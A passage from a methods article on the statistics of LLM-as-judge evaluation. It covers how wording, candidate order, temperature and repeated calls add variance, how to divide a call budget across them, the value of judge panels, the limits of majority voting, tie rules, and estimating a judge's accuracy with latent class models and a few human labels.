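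Even so, the choice of judge was the largest source of uncertainty in this benchmark, and more votes or wordings from one judge cannot reduce it. Messing's results on MMLU, which involve no judge, also suggest that rewording can have little effect on an average. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and the three prompt-related terms made up 2.7% of the variance. About 94% of the verdicts in the safety benchmark were "safe", which left few borderline cases for a prompt to change. A developer should measure the effect of wording on the task at hand before assuming it is large or negligible.

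Many published intervals leave out even the variation between items. For example, the leaderboard intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing reanalysed the results to allow for differences between tasks and between the programs that ran the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

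### What to report

A reader can't tell from "70% for A, 95% interval 0.41 to 0.89" what would have to change for the result to change. The developer should state:

1. The target: the vote rate under one setup, the average over a fixed list of wordings, or the average over wordings of a certain kind. For a benchmark, this includes whether the claim extends to new items.
2. The wordings: how many there were, their full text, and whether the developer chose them before seeing any votes.
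3. The candidate orders: one order, both equally, or a fresh shuffle on each call.
4. The calls per setup, with the number that produced a usable vote.
5. The unit of clustering, the number of clusters, and the method behind the interval. Miller suggests printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

A complete statement for the eight-wording votes would read, "The judge voted for A in 28 of 40 calls, with five calls under each of eight wordings written in advance. The candidate order was shuffled on every call, and every vote was usable. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's average rate of voting for A over similar wordings is 0.41 to 0.89, calculated with the Wilson method adjusted for clustering by wording, with seven degrees of freedom."

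## Dividing a call budget and setting the temperature

An interval of 0.41 to 0.89 is wide for 40 calls. The developer could have learned more by dividing the same calls differently.

With K wordings and R calls under each, the variance of the average is

σ_P²/K + σ_S²/(KR).

The eight-wording votes give estimates of 0.0868 for σ_P² and 0.1375 for σ_S². The table uses them to compare ways of spending 40 calls, with the candidate order shuffled on every call:

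| How the developer spends 40 calls | Variance from wording | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 40 times | 0.0868 | 0.0034 | 0.30 |
| Eight wordings, five times each | 0.0108 | 0.0034 | 0.12 |
| Twenty wordings, twice each | 0.0043 | 0.0034 | 0.088 |
| Forty wordings, once each | 0.0022 | 0.0034 | 0.075 |

The sampling term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of calls. Adding wordings shrinks the prompt-level term, so if writing them takes no extra effort, the best plan is to use a different wording for each call. If wording had no effect on the judge, every row would be equally precise, so spreading the calls across wordings would do no harm.

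### When new wordings are expensive

Wordings do cost something, because someone has to write each one and check that it asks the same question as the others. Let c_P be the cost of a new wording and c_S the cost of a call. K wordings with R calls each then cost K(c_P + Rc_S). A budget of C pays for C/(c_P + Rc_S) wordings, which makes the variance

(σ_P² + σ_S²/R)(c_P + Rc_S)/C.

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on R. One is Rc_Sσ_P², which grows with R, and the other is c_Pσ_S²/R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of calls per wording is

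R = √((c_P/c_S) × (σ_S²/σ_P²)).

For the eight-wording votes, σ_S²/σ_P² is 1.58. If a new wording uses as much of the budget as ten calls, the formula gives R = √15.8, or about 4 calls per wording. Any R from 2 to 8 gives a variance within about 10% of the minimum, so the exact value matters little. When the formula gives a value below 1, the developer should make one call per wording.

The cost ratio depends heavily on how many items share the wordings. If writing a wording takes $5 of someone's time and a call costs one cent, a wording used for a single item costs as much as 500 calls, and the best R is about 28. If the developer uses the same wordings on 250 items, each item's share of the writing cost is only two calls, and the best R falls to about 2. Many repeats can therefore make sense for a one-off decision but are hard to justify on a benchmark. Even a one-off decision should use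 somewhat more wordings than the formula suggests, because the formula minimises the variance without accounting for the large t multipliers that come with few wordings.

### Why a pilot needs repeats

Making one call under each of 40 wordings gives a valid interval for the average over wordings. But the formula requires separate estimates of σ_P² and σ_S², so a pilot has to include at least two calls in each setup, as in the crossed design.

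A rough pilot is enough to choose R. The best R is inversely proportional to σ_P, so if the true σ_P is twice the estimate, the best R is half the calculated one, but using the calculated R still keeps the variance close to its minimum. In Messing's simulations of whole benchmarks, pilots of this kind always identified the most useful change to the design when the data followed the assumed model.

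### Two ways to use four calls

For developers who can make only a few calls per item, Feng and colleagues compare two designs for four calls. The first uses two prompt wordings, each in both candidate orders. The second uses four wordings, two with A first and two with B first. Both designs cancel the average effect of order because each order gets two votes.

They differ in how they handle the rest of the variation. Write U_P for the variation between wordings after averaging over the two orders, and U_I for the interaction, which is the variation in the order effect from one wording to another. In the first design, every wording appears in both orders, so the interaction cancels, but the average covers only two wordings and contains U_P/2. The second design averages over four wordings, which reduces that term to U_P/4, but the interaction no longer cancels and adds U_I/4. With many wordings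 to choose from, the second design's mean-square error minus the first's is therefore

(U_I − U_P)/4.

Four wordings are better when wording matters more on its own than through its interaction with order. In practice the choice may hardly matter. In Feng and colleagues' temperature experiment, these two effects were almost equal for both judges at every temperature. Across ten settings, the design they chose using development data had a test accuracy within 1.77 percentage points of either design used throughout.

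### What a lower temperature does to the two variances

Lowering the temperature makes a judge's calls more consistent, so it looks like a way to avoid repeated calls. To find out what else it changes, Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B-IT at temperatures 1, 0.2 and 0. They used 40 items and 48 wordings in both orders, and called each judge four times for each combination at each temperature, or 46,080 times per judge.

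Their sampling component is the chance that two calls in the same setup disagree. The other components are the extra disagreement that comes from changing the setup. (For a two-way verdict, these numbers are twice the variances used elsewhere, which makes no difference to their ratios.) The last two rows of the table are calculations from the published components:

| | Qwen, temp. 1 | Qwen, temp. 0.2 | Qwen, temp. 0 | Gemma, temp. 1 | Gemma, temp. 0 |
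|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.354 | 0.083 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Wording | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Order | 0.055 | 0.147 | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.063 |
| Interaction of wording and order | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Share common to votes in one setup (ρ) | 18% | 72% | 98% | 68% | 99.9% |
| Worth of ten votes in one setup | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.02 | 1.4 | 1.00 |

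At temperature 0, Qwen almost always gave the same verdict when a setup was repeated, but its verdicts depended more on the wording and much more on the order than at temperature 1. For a claim about the average over wordings and both orders, ten votes from one setup at temperature 1 provided as much evidence as nearly four independent votes. At temperature 0, they provided only as much as one. Gemma's votes were already fairly consistent at temperature 1, so there was less evidence to lose by lowering the temperature.

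The usual checks would have missed the change. The chance that Qwen gave the same verdict under two different wordings rose from 57% to 71% because there was less random disagreement, but the rise could be mistaken for greater robustness to wording.

Qwen's wording component rose by an estimated factor of nearly five, with an interval of 3.3 to 8.5. Feng and colleagues' most conservative interval for the original data included no change, but repeating the experiment gave strong evidence of an increase. A replication planned in advance found an increase of 0.045, with an interval of 0.040 to 0.051. On 320 new items and 24 new wordings, the increases were 0.026 to 0.042 for Qwen and 0.007 to 0.011 for Gemma, and every interval was above zero. Both judges are open-weight models with reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect may differ in other models or with reasoning on.

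### Why cooling makes wordings disagree

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a model of two wordings. Under one wording, the judge's logit for A is higher by a, and under the other, its logit for B is higher by the same amount. At temperature T, the vote rates for A are 1/(1 + e^(−a/T)) and 1/(1 + e^(a/T)), and

σ_P² = ¼ tanh²(a/(2T)), σ_S² = ¼ − σ_P².

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Lowering T therefore moves variance from sampling to wording, while the total stays at one quarter. With a = 1, the numbers are:

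| Temperature | Vote rates for A | σ_P² | σ_S² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% and 27% | 0.053 | 0.197 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 88% and 12% | 0.145 | 0.105 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% and 0.7% | 0.243 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 100% and 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The judge's leanings are the same in every row. At temperature 1, sampling hides most of the conflict between the two wordings. At temperature 0, the wording alone determines each vote, as with the wording-bound judge.

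If both wordings lean towards A, lowering the temperature eventually removes the difference between their vote rates, because both rates approach 100%. Whether the average prompt-level variance rises therefore depends on how many items have wordings that lean in opposite directions. The same reasoning applies to candidate order, and Qwen's order component rose more than its wording component.

### Choosing a temperature

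A low temperature is a bad choice for a developer who uses one setup, but it can be a good one for a developer who uses many. Suppose the developer collects ten votes from Qwen. The components above imply that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 would make the mean-square error around the average over setups about 2.5 times as large if all ten votes came from one random setup. If they came from ten different wordings, five in each order, it would cut the error by about 70%. Feng and colleagues observed a similar reduction in actual groups of four balanced votes, where the error fell from 0.096 to 0.029.

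Cooling helps the second developer because on many items most setups favour the same answer, and a cooled judge gives the same verdict in nearly all of them. But cooling also changes the average that the votes estimate. A judge that votes for A 60% of the time under every wording at temperature 1 will vote for A every time at temperature 0, so the cooled votes show which answer it prefers but not how slight the preference is. Cooling can also leave the developer without a majority. It raised the share of Qwen's four-vote groups that split evenly from 19% to 39%.

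The best number of repeats also depends on the temperature. If adding a wording uses as much of the budget as ten calls and the developer balances the orders, Qwen's variance components give about 18 calls per wording at temperature 1, 5 at temperature 0.2, and the minimum of one per order at temperature 0. The pilot therefore has to run at the temperature the developer will use, which is the production temperature if the claim is about a judge in production.

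For models that don't accept a temperature setting, reasoning may be the nearest control. In a test on 32 items, letting Gemma reason before its verdict raised the sampling component from 0.013 to 0.093 under the plain instructions. The component also rose on 80 new items, by 0.053. Repeated votes are therefore likely to be more useful with reasoning on, although reasoning also changes how the judge reaches its verdict.

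### Giving some items more calls than others

A judge may be nearly certain about one item and undecided about the next, so giving every item the same number of calls can be wasteful. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents a rule intended to minimise the largest error on any item. Each new call goes to the item whose average score has the largest variance, σ_i²/n_i, where σ_i² is the variance of a single score for item i and n_i is the number of calls it has had. The number of calls per item ends up proportional to σ_i², so an item with four times the single-score variance gets four times the calls.

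The developer doesn't know the variances in advance, so the practical version of the method starts with an equal number of calls on every item and then uses deliberately high estimates of the variances. Otherwise, an item whose first few scores happened to agree could get too few calls.

Saha and colleagues tested the method in a simulation on 1,000 chatbot answers. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano had each scored every answer 30 times on four qualities, and the simulation drew its calls from those stored scores. The researchers report that the method needs about half as many calls as equal allocation. Their detailed results are a little less favourable, since the method with 50,000 calls matched or beat equal allocation with 100,000 in only four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. The method also needs a large budget. Its first phase, which divides calls equally, used about 20 calls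 per answer, so a developer with ten calls per answer could not have finished it.

The method assumes that scores scatter around the true value, which is a poor assumption when all the calls use one prompt. An item whose verdict depends entirely on the wording will get identical votes under any one wording, so its measured variance will be zero and the rule will give more calls to other items instead. Drawing a new wording and order at random for each call would fix this, because the variance the rule uses would then include both σ_P² and σ_S². The items most sensitive to wording would then get more calls.

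### Items, wordings, repeats or judges

For a benchmark average, the same budget could also buy more items or more judges. Messing projected the cost and standard error of 360 designs for the AILuminate safety benchmark, starting from 141 items with one prompt, one judge and no repeats:

| Design for 141 items | Cost | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one judge, one call | 1× | None |
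| Three prompts, three judges, one call each | 9× | 49% |
| Five prompts, three judges, eight calls each | 120× | A further 5% |

Calls beyond roughly the first 1,000 achieved very little. Most of the 49% gain probably comes from the added judges, because the choice of judge was the largest source of variance in this benchmark. The gain would probably be smaller for a developer making a claim about only one judge.

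Repeating questions can waste calls. In Messing's experiment on MMLU, which involved no judge, asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using new questions first and new prompts once the questions ran out. With large budgets, the second plan also had about half the error of asking each question once under a single prompt, an approach that could not improve further after it had used every question.

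### Adding other judge models

Using different models seems to provide only slightly more independent evidence than repeating one judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their votes were worth only about two independent votes. Five of the models were already worth 1.96, and the ceiling is about 2.6 however many similar judges join the panel. By comparison, ten repeated votes from one judge were worth just under two at best on Zhang and Martinez's balanced split, although the items and models were different.

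The panel was no better than its best member. Its majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for Qwen3-32B alone, and on two related datasets the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a developer needs labelled examples to identify the best judge, so the panel still offers some protection against picking a poor one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The ten were five small open-weight models, each prompted in two styles, one asking for a direct comparison and the other for separate ratings. A single model's errors under the two styles were less correlated than different models' errors on one dataset, but more correlated on another. So it isn't clear that a new model adds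 more independent evidence than a new way of asking the same model.

Stronger judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 items, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Mixing six frontier models with five open-weight ones raised that number to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was still less accurate than that of the three strong judges, at 91.5% against 93.3%, so a high effective number of votes does not make up for less accurate judges.

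Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend adaptive allocation to judges with different prices. Their best plan assigns each item to the single judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. This result depends on all the judges being right on average. If they aren't, the rule can favour a cheap judge that makes the same mistake every time, because its variance is close to zero. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real judges may have biases that their model leaves out.

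*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use several judges on a benchmark without increasing the total number of calls. The judges take turns, so each one scores an equal share of the answers. The average over that panel then contains no error from the choice of judge. In the paper's tests with five judges and five calls per question, taking turns gave 30% to 35% less variance than picking a judge at random for each call.

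A developer with one judge can rotate wordings in the same way. Giving each of ten wordings a tenth of the items reduces the error from a wording's overall strictness as much as judging every item under all ten, with a tenth of the calls. The developer should assign wordings at random, so that the assignment can't line up with a pattern in the items, as it did in the early build of Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark. Rotation is a poor way to compare individual items or wordings, because a difference between two items could come from the wordings they got.

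## Judging whether the majority verdict is correct

A well-spent budget gives a precise estimate of how often a judge votes for an answer, but that answer may still be the wrong one. Suppose a judge compares two answers to each of two questions. It picks the better answer on 60% of calls for the first question and on 40% of calls for the second. The table gives the chance that the majority is right:

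| Votes | Judge right on 60% of calls | Judge right on 40% of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Extra votes make the majority more reliable on the first question and less reliable on the second. The developer can't tell from the votes which kind of question they have, because the votes split about 60–40 on both.

### Voting settles on the most common answer

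Bay and Yearick prove the same result for any number of possible answers. As a model makes more attempts at a problem, the share of attempts that give each answer approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the most common answer becomes the model's most probable answer. Voting accuracy on the problem therefore approaches 100% if that answer is right and zero if it is wrong. Over a whole benchmark, accuracy levels off at the share of problems where the most probable answer is right.

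They measured this plateau on the log of 500 maths problems described earlier, with 256 attempts at each. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45% after about 64 attempts and hardly improved it afterwards, yet at least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of problems. On an easier set of school maths problems, a larger model was right 77% of the time with one attempt and 87% with voting, although it found the right answer to every problem at least once in 10,000 attempts.

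These figures describe sampled solutions, not judge verdicts. Wrong solutions to a maths problem are spread over many different answers, so the right answer can win the vote with far fewer than half the attempts. A judge choosing between two answers has only one way to be wrong, so the better answer needs more than half the votes. The model was right in more than half its attempts on only 20% of the 500 problems. If all its wrong attempts at a problem had given the same answer, voting would have lowered its accuracy from 27% to 20%.

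### What ten unanimous votes are worth

The strength of a unanimous result as evidence depends on how often the judge is unanimously wrong, even though it looks like much stronger evidence than a 60–40 split.

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers, A and B, on 75% of single votes, whichever one is better. The developer starts with no reason to favour either answer, and then all ten votes go to A. Each vote for A is three times as likely if A is better (0.75) as if B is better (0.25). If the votes were independent once the better answer is fixed, ten votes for A would move the odds from even to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1 in favour of A.

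That calculation assumes the judge has a 75% chance of being right on every item. A real judge can be right on nearly every call for one item and wrong on nearly every call for another, and still average 75%. The *beta-binomial* model allows for this by giving each item its own vote rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The spread of the distribution depends on ρ, which here is the correlation between votes on one item, measured across items with the same true answer. Bay and Yearick give formulas for the distribution's two parameters, which for this judge are

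α = 0.75(1 − ρ)/ρ, β = 0.25(1 − ρ)/ρ.

If A is better and the first j votes all went to A, the next vote goes to A with probability (α + j)/(α + β + j). If B is better, the probability is (β + j)/(α + β + j). The next vote for A multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, in which the denominators cancel. After n unanimous votes,

odds = α/β × (α + 1)/(β + 1) × … × (α + n − 1)/(β + n − 1).

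With a ρ of 0.7, α is 0.321 and β is 0.107. The first vote multiplies the odds by 3, the second by 1.19, the third by 1.10 and the tenth by 1.02. Ten unanimous votes together give odds of about 5.2 to 1, or an 84% chance that A is better, compared with 75% after a single vote.

| ρ | Odds after ten unanimous votes | Chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |
| 0.3 | 26 to 1 | 96% |
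| 0.5 | 9.4 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |

In the same model with a ρ of 0.7, all of the judge's votes would go to the better answer on about 58 items in 100 and to the worse one on about 11. If the votes were independent, those figures would be about six in 100 and about one in a million.

A ρ of 0.7 is close to the median in Zhang and Martinez's data. Their correlation is the right kind to use here because it compares items with the same true label, but the value of 0.7 is only an illustration for a judge they didn't test.

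More unanimous votes add little evidence. With a ρ of 0.7, a hundred unanimous votes give odds of about 8.5 to 1 that the verdict is correct, and a thousand give about 14 to 1. Even this growth depends on the exact shape of the beta distribution near 0 and 1, which is hard to check with ten votes per item. If a judge always chose the better answer on 60% of items and always chose the worse one on 5%, the odds would settle at 12 to 1 however many votes the developer collected.

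### How much accuracy voting adds

Zhang and Martinez simulated a judge that wrongly accepts 15% of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, with 250 items and ten votes on each. They varied only the correlation between votes on the same item:

| ρ | Accuracy of one vote | Accuracy of the majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.863 | 0.996 |
| 0.25 | 0.865 | 0.927 |
| 0.50 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
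| 0.75 | 0.862 | 0.867 |
| 0.90 | 0.865 | 0.865 |

With independent votes, the majority is almost always right. With a ρ of 0.9, nine extra votes bring no improvement at all.

Voting helps real judges somewhat. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary-labelling test, the majority of three runs beat the average single run by 1.2 to 2.5 points. For Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, the majority also beat the best of the three runs.

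These gains are compatible with the simulation, because voting can change the result only on items where the runs disagree. It cannot correct a mistake that all three runs make. If the judges used the two labels about equally often, the paper's consistency figures imply that the three runs split 2–1 on about 16% of summaries for Qwen 3 and about half for Llama 3.1. The majority would then have had to be right on roughly 60% of those split summaries to produce the reported gains.

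Feng and colleagues measured how much of a judge's error comes from scatter in the votes. For each group of four balanced votes, they calculated the squared distance between the group's vote shares and a unanimous vote for the right answer. That distance combines the scatter of the groups around the judge's average with the gap between that average and the right answer. For Qwen at temperature 1, scatter accounted for 0.096 of a total of 0.485, or about a fifth. Unlimited votes and wordings would remove only that fifth. Some of the remaining error is harmless, since a judge that votes for the right answer 70% of the time would still have a correct majority without being unanimous.

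Voting can also make a judge less accurate. If a judge is right 95% of the time on 40 items and 45% of the time on 60 others, a single vote is right 65% of the time overall. A majority of very many votes is right on only the first 40 items, or 40% of the total.

### What happens when the votes are tied

Balancing the candidate orders turns the verdicts of a position-bound judge into ties, so the developer needs a rule for handling them.

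Feng and colleagues use an example in which a judge picks the right answer on 60% of calls. The developer collects two votes in each order and accepts a verdict only if one answer gets at least three of the four. If order has no effect, the verdict is right 48% of the time, wrong 18% of the time and tied 35% of the time. Suppose instead that the judge always picks the right answer when it comes first, but only 20% of the time when it comes second. The average is still 60%, and the vote shares vary less from one group of four to the next, but the verdict is right only 36% of the time and tied 64% of the time. If a coin toss decided ties, the judge affected by order would do better, with 68% accuracy against 65% for the other.

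The choice of rule had a large effect on the result of their temperature experiment. Lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 raised its share of even splits by 19.69 percentage points. A strict rule abstains on ties, and the accuracy figures count abstentions as failures. Under that rule, lowering the temperature appeared to reduce accuracy by 1.88 percentage points. When the same votes were scored with a coin toss for each 2–2 split, it appeared to raise accuracy by 7.97 points. A coin toss is right half the time, so changing the rule raised the estimated effect by half the increase in even splits, or 9.84 points.

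Neither accuracy change is clearly different from zero on these 40 items, but the difference between the rules is (interval 1.68 to 18.01 points). For Gemma, which had few even splits at either temperature, the rule made a difference of only 0.47 points.

The best rule depends on how bad it is to have no verdict. Under the strict rule, lowering Qwen's temperature reduced wrong verdicts by 12.8 points and increased abstentions by 14.7. On those estimates, the lower temperature is better if an abstention is less than about 87% as bad as an error, for instance because a person can easily settle the tie. These estimates are very uncertain, though, and the data firmly support the lower temperature only when an abstention is less than about 17% as bad.

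Abstentions can make voting look worse than a single call. On 120 new items, one call was about 2.5 points more accurate than four balanced votes, averaged across eight combinations of judge, temperature and tie rule. Choosing between the two methods for each combination, based on calls about other items, did 0.9 points better than always using one call. A developer should therefore fix the tie rule before seeing the votes and report the number of ties alongside the accuracy.

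### Consistency and agreement with people

The judge whose votes agree most often may not be the most reliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured how consistent two small judges were and how closely their scores matched human ratings. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times with the same instructions.

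| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% of answers | 92.3% of answers |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA was the more consistent judge, but its scores were further from the human ones. Averaging its three scores would barely change its tendency to score answers 23 points too high. The two judges' confidence intervals for correlation with the human scores overlap widely, so that difference could be chance, but their intervals for average distance from the human scores are well apart. On maths questions, LLaMA's scores were almost uncorrelated with the human scores (0.026).

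Tiwari's study is small, both its judges are several generations old, and it doesn't show that consistent judges are usually worse. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on summaries, the three judges ranked in the same order for consistency and accuracy. Consistency may go with accuracy in some groups of judges, but a developer can't assume that it does. Tiwari's two judges agreed more with each other than either did with people, so a second judge's agreement would not have established that a verdict was correct.

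### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

The odds that a unanimous vote is correct depend on the judge's accuracy, which a developer without labelled items doesn't know. The developer can try to estimate it from the votes with a *latent class model*, in which the true label of each item is hidden, or "latent". For a judge that accepts or rejects responses, the model has three unknowns: the share of responses that are correct, the *false acceptance rate* (how often the judge accepts an incorrect response) and the *false rejection rate* (how often it rejects a correct one).

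The binomial version of the model assumes that votes on an item are independent given its true label. A judge with a false acceptance rate of 20% would then accept a typical incorrect response on about two votes out of ten. These minority votes would make it possible to estimate the judge's error rate without knowing the labels.

When votes are correlated, disagreement among votes on the same item no longer reveals the judge's error rate. Suppose the judge accepts one in five incorrect responses on all ten votes and rejects the rest on all ten. Its false acceptance rate is 20%, but the votes on every item are unanimous. The binomial model therefore fits best with an error rate near zero, and it classifies the wrongly accepted responses as correct.

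Zhang and Martinez replace it with a beta-binomial version, which adds ρ as a fourth unknown. Each item has its own acceptance rate, as in the unanimous-votes calculation, so an incorrect response can receive ten acceptances.

The extra unknown requires more votes per item. With N votes, the number of acceptances can be anything from 0 to N. The probabilities of those N + 1 totals must add up to one, so the data provide N independent quantities. Three votes are enough for the binomial model's three unknowns but not for four. Four votes provide four quantities, but the equations can have two solutions. For example, these two judges produce exactly the same distribution of totals from four votes:

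| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are correct | 50% | 25% |
| False acceptance rate | 15% | 38% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 5% |
| ρ | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A fifth vote distinguishes these two, and Zhang and Martinez prove that five votes per item are enough for almost all possible values. When ρ is exactly 1, no number of votes is enough, because every vote repeats the first.

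They tested both versions on their seven judges, comparing the estimates with error rates computed from human labels. The two splits of the data, each with 21 combinations of judge and prompt, gave these results for nominal 95% intervals:

| Model | Split | Intervals containing the false acceptance rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | Balanced | 0 of 21 | 4 points |
| Binomial | Harder | 0 of 21 | 6 points |
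| Beta-binomial | Balanced | 19 of 21 (0.905) | 53 points |
| Beta-binomial | Harder | 12 of 21 (0.571) | 38 points |

The binomial model was wrong in all 42 settings, always underestimating the judge's total error. The beta-binomial intervals are much more reliable, but on the balanced split they cover about half of the possible range, and an interval that wide often gives little information about whether a judge is good enough to use.

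The beta-binomial model also becomes less accurate when correlation is high. In the simulation, the false acceptance and false rejection rates summed to 0.25. With ten votes per item, the model underestimated this sum by 0.10 at a ρ of 0.75 and by 0.19 at a ρ of 0.9, even though the data followed the model's assumptions.

The results depend most on the *acceptance gap*, which is the judge's acceptance rate for correct responses minus its acceptance rate for incorrect ones. Zhang and Martinez measured how often the model ranks a random correct response above a random incorrect one, where guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.96 when the gap was above 0.8 and 0.48 when it was below 0.2. Under the benchmark's own prompt, gemma-3-1b-it accepted 88% of correct responses and 79% of incorrect ones on the balanced split, so an acceptance was almost no evidence that a response was correct.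 The model's ranking for that judge scored 0.56.

In seven settings on the harder split, where the judge had no reference answer, it accepted incorrect responses at least as often as correct ones. We can't tell from the votes alone that a judge favors incorrect responses, because swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" explains the same totals equally well. The model assumes that the judge accepts correct responses more often, so in all seven settings it ranked the responses worse than guessing would.

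### What a few human labels can repair

Human labels can show whether the gap is positive. In each setting, Zhang and Martinez gave the model the true labels of 10% of the items. The average error in the estimated share of correct responses fell from 12.2 points to 2.7 where the gap was positive, and from 27.3 points to 4.0 where it was zero or negative. They chose the labelled items so that their share of correct responses matched the overall share, so these results overstate how useful a small random set of labels would be.

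A separate simulation used labels for 50 randomly chosen items out of 500. When the gap was 0.75, combining the labels with ten votes per item gave a typical error of 3.7 points, compared with 6.8 for the labels alone. When the gap was 0.2, the errors were 6.4 and 6.5 points, so the 5,000 votes barely reduced the error.

The labels didn't improve the classification of individual items. In three settings with a gap of about 0.16, the ranking score was 0.65 without labels, 0.52 with 5% of items labelled and 0.65 with half of them labelled. With only 5% labelled, the model sometimes got the direction of the gap wrong. When a judge treats correct and incorrect responses almost alike, an item's votes contain little information about its true label, and labels on other items can't supply it. The developer then needs a better judge or a human verdict on that item.

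For an overall rate, *prediction-powered inference* needs fewer assumptions. It requires the labelled items to be a random sample, but it doesn't require a model of how the judge's errors arise. The estimate is the share of positive majority verdicts among the unlabelled items, plus the average difference between the human label and the majority verdict on the labelled items. In the same simulation, its typical error was 4.8 points when the gap was 0.75 and 8.9 points when the gap was 0.2. The larger error was worse than using the labels alone, because the judge's verdicts mostly added noise.

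A developer can check majority verdicts in a similar way, by labelling a random sample of items and counting how often the majority was right at each vote split. For the judge in the unanimous-votes example, with a ρ of 0.7, about 69 of 100 labelled items would have unanimous verdicts. About 58 of those verdicts would be right, an accuracy of 84% with a Wilson interval of 74% to 91%. This calculation doesn't need a value for ρ or a beta distribution, but it applies only to similar items under the same voting procedure.

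The labels should come from the developer's own task. *Reliability without Validity* found that some judges moved by as many as 14 places in a ranking of 21 when the benchmark changed. It also found that every judge's raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than its agreement corrected for chance. If 94% of chatbot replies are safe, a judge that always answers "safe" agrees with the labels 94% of the time without detecting any unsafe replies. The developer should therefore check a judge's accuracy on safe and unsafe replies separately.

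People also disagree about what the right verdict is. On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier found 82.7% agreement between human judges and 71.9% between Qwen 3 and humans. In a set of summaries rated by both experts and paid online workers, agreement between the two groups was never above 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge's measured accuracy could therefore depend on which group supplied the labels, so the developer has to decide whose judgment counts before collecting them.
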